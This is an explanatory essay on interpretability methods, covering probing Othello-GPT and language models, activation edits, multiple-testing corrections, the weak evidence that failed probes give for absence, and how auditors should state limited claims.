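Nanda at first believed that a group of neurons in the fifth layer computed which squares were empty. This puzzled him, because a single attention layer can probably do that. He then found that the neurons' outputs matched the weights for the move scores even more closely than they matched the direction for empty squares, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. A move is legal only if its square is empty, so a neuron that raises a move's score can be mistaken for one that detects an empty square.

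Unsupervised methods need no labels, but they also miss things. Most features of sparse autoencoders trained on Othello-GPT did not match single squares, although a linear probe could read nearly the whole board, so a missing feature is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. Belinkov also describes a method by Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) that learns its own categories. It recovered known properties, such as whether a word refers to a person, and found others that standard datasets do not label.

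### Change the activations or the input

Editing a model's activations to test for a representation requires a candidate representation and often careful tuning. In 2022, such edits gave the strongest evidence that Othello-GPT represented the board state, although they could not show whether the representation was linear.

A failed edit is also a null result, with the same limits as a failed probe. Nanda's edits worked only at some layers and edit sizes, so a researcher who tried one combination might have concluded that the network does not use its board representation. Edits to language models have given mixed results. Belinkov describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to edit activations, which improved the model's verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from activations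 and found that removing some easily probed properties made little difference to the model's predictions.

Changing the input is a simpler test, and it works even when no probe has found anything. If two move lists lead to boards that differ only in who owns one disc, and the network correctly predicts different legal moves for each, it must distinguish the boards somehow. Othello-GPT's 0.01% error rate is similar evidence, because the legal moves depend on who owns the discs, but it doesn't show that the network keeps a representation of the board. If the output stays the same when the input changes, the concept may still matter for untested inputs.

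### The cost of trying many labels

The more sets of labels a researcher tries, the more likely it is that a probe will succeed on one of them by chance. If a researcher tries 20 meaningless labels and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, provided that the tests are independent. There can be many labels to try, because a yes-or-no property can be multiplied by any subset of the context variables. Ten yes-or-no context variables allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the property.

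Researchers can limit the problem by choosing labels, layers and probe types on one part of the data, reporting the score on another, and stating how many combinations they tried. Garg advises stating the target, the simple facts behind the floor and the full input before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a nested series of floors where several are reasonable.

Hai and Li show how much correcting for multiple tests can matter. Of their 216 tests, 162 detected a demographic attribute. A correction that keeps the expected share of false detections to 5% left 159, and the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, left 109. The Othello result doesn't need this correction, because the jump in accuracy on held-out games is far too large to come from trying a handful of labels.

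A wide search strengthens a claim of absence because every failed probe adds evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing, and that the network probably relies on something like a look-up table. The evidence is stronger when the probes differ more from one another.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a network encodes a concept or doesn't. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the chosen labels fit the network's own description. When they fit, a probe at any one layer has an independent 50% chance of success. When they don't, or when the concept is absent, every probe fails. After failures at k layers, the probability that the network encodes the concept is

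(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ) / (1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ).

| Evidence | Probability that the network encodes the concept |
|---|---|
| Before any probe | 50% |
| One layer fails | 37.5% |
| Eight layers fail | 16.9% |
| Any number of further layers fail | Never below 16.7% |
| Many layers fail with each of two independent sets of labels | About 3.8% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the linear probes' failure at eight layers in 2022 was much weaker evidence of absence than eight independent failures would have been. The probes all used the same absolute labels, so they could all fail for the same reason. Testing a second set of labels would have been more informative than probing any number of extra layers.

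However many labels are tested, the network may still represent the feature in a way the probes miss. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the network's activations for them must differ, but the activations may also differ when the outputs are the same. A probe can therefore prove absence only if it preserves all the information in the activations. A linear probe for one Othello square uses only two directions in a 512-dimensional activation space.

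A weak probe can miss what a network represents. A more powerful probe does not solve the problem, because it can compute whatever the input determines, even if the network does not represent it.

### What an auditor can claim

An auditor who wants to say that a model lacks a concept usually means that the model does not compute it or act on it. Failed probes alone do not support that claim. They support a narrower one that names the conditions and gives an upper limit, such as:

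"On this kind of text, linear and nonlinear probes at every layer recovered at most 5% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling for each of these six sets of labels. The test would have detected an AUROC of 0.55 in 80% of audits."

The upper limit of the confidence interval matters because a result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a large effect. With 100 sentences, a measured AUROC of 0.55 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.66, so the auditor could rule out only scores above about 0.66.

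The auditor should also check whether the neutral examples are actually neutral. Hai and Li used sentences about professions with no gender markers as neutral text. When they labelled these sentences by whether men or women dominate the occupation, linear probes separated the two groups perfectly in all six models tested. An audit that looked only for words such as "he" and "she" would have treated these sentences as containing no information about gender. Only 16 professions had such labels, so the result may not hold for a wider range of jobs.

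Behavioural tests can support a separate claim about use. For example, the auditor could swap "he" for "she" in a set of prompts and report how much the model's answers change. Hai and Li point out that even a successful probe is evidence about a model's representations, not about harm in practice, so an audit needs both probes and behavioural tests.

If the auditor also publishes the labels and gives others access to the activations, someone with a better idea can test it on the same network. Nanda was able to do this for Othello-GPT because Li and colleagues had released its weights.
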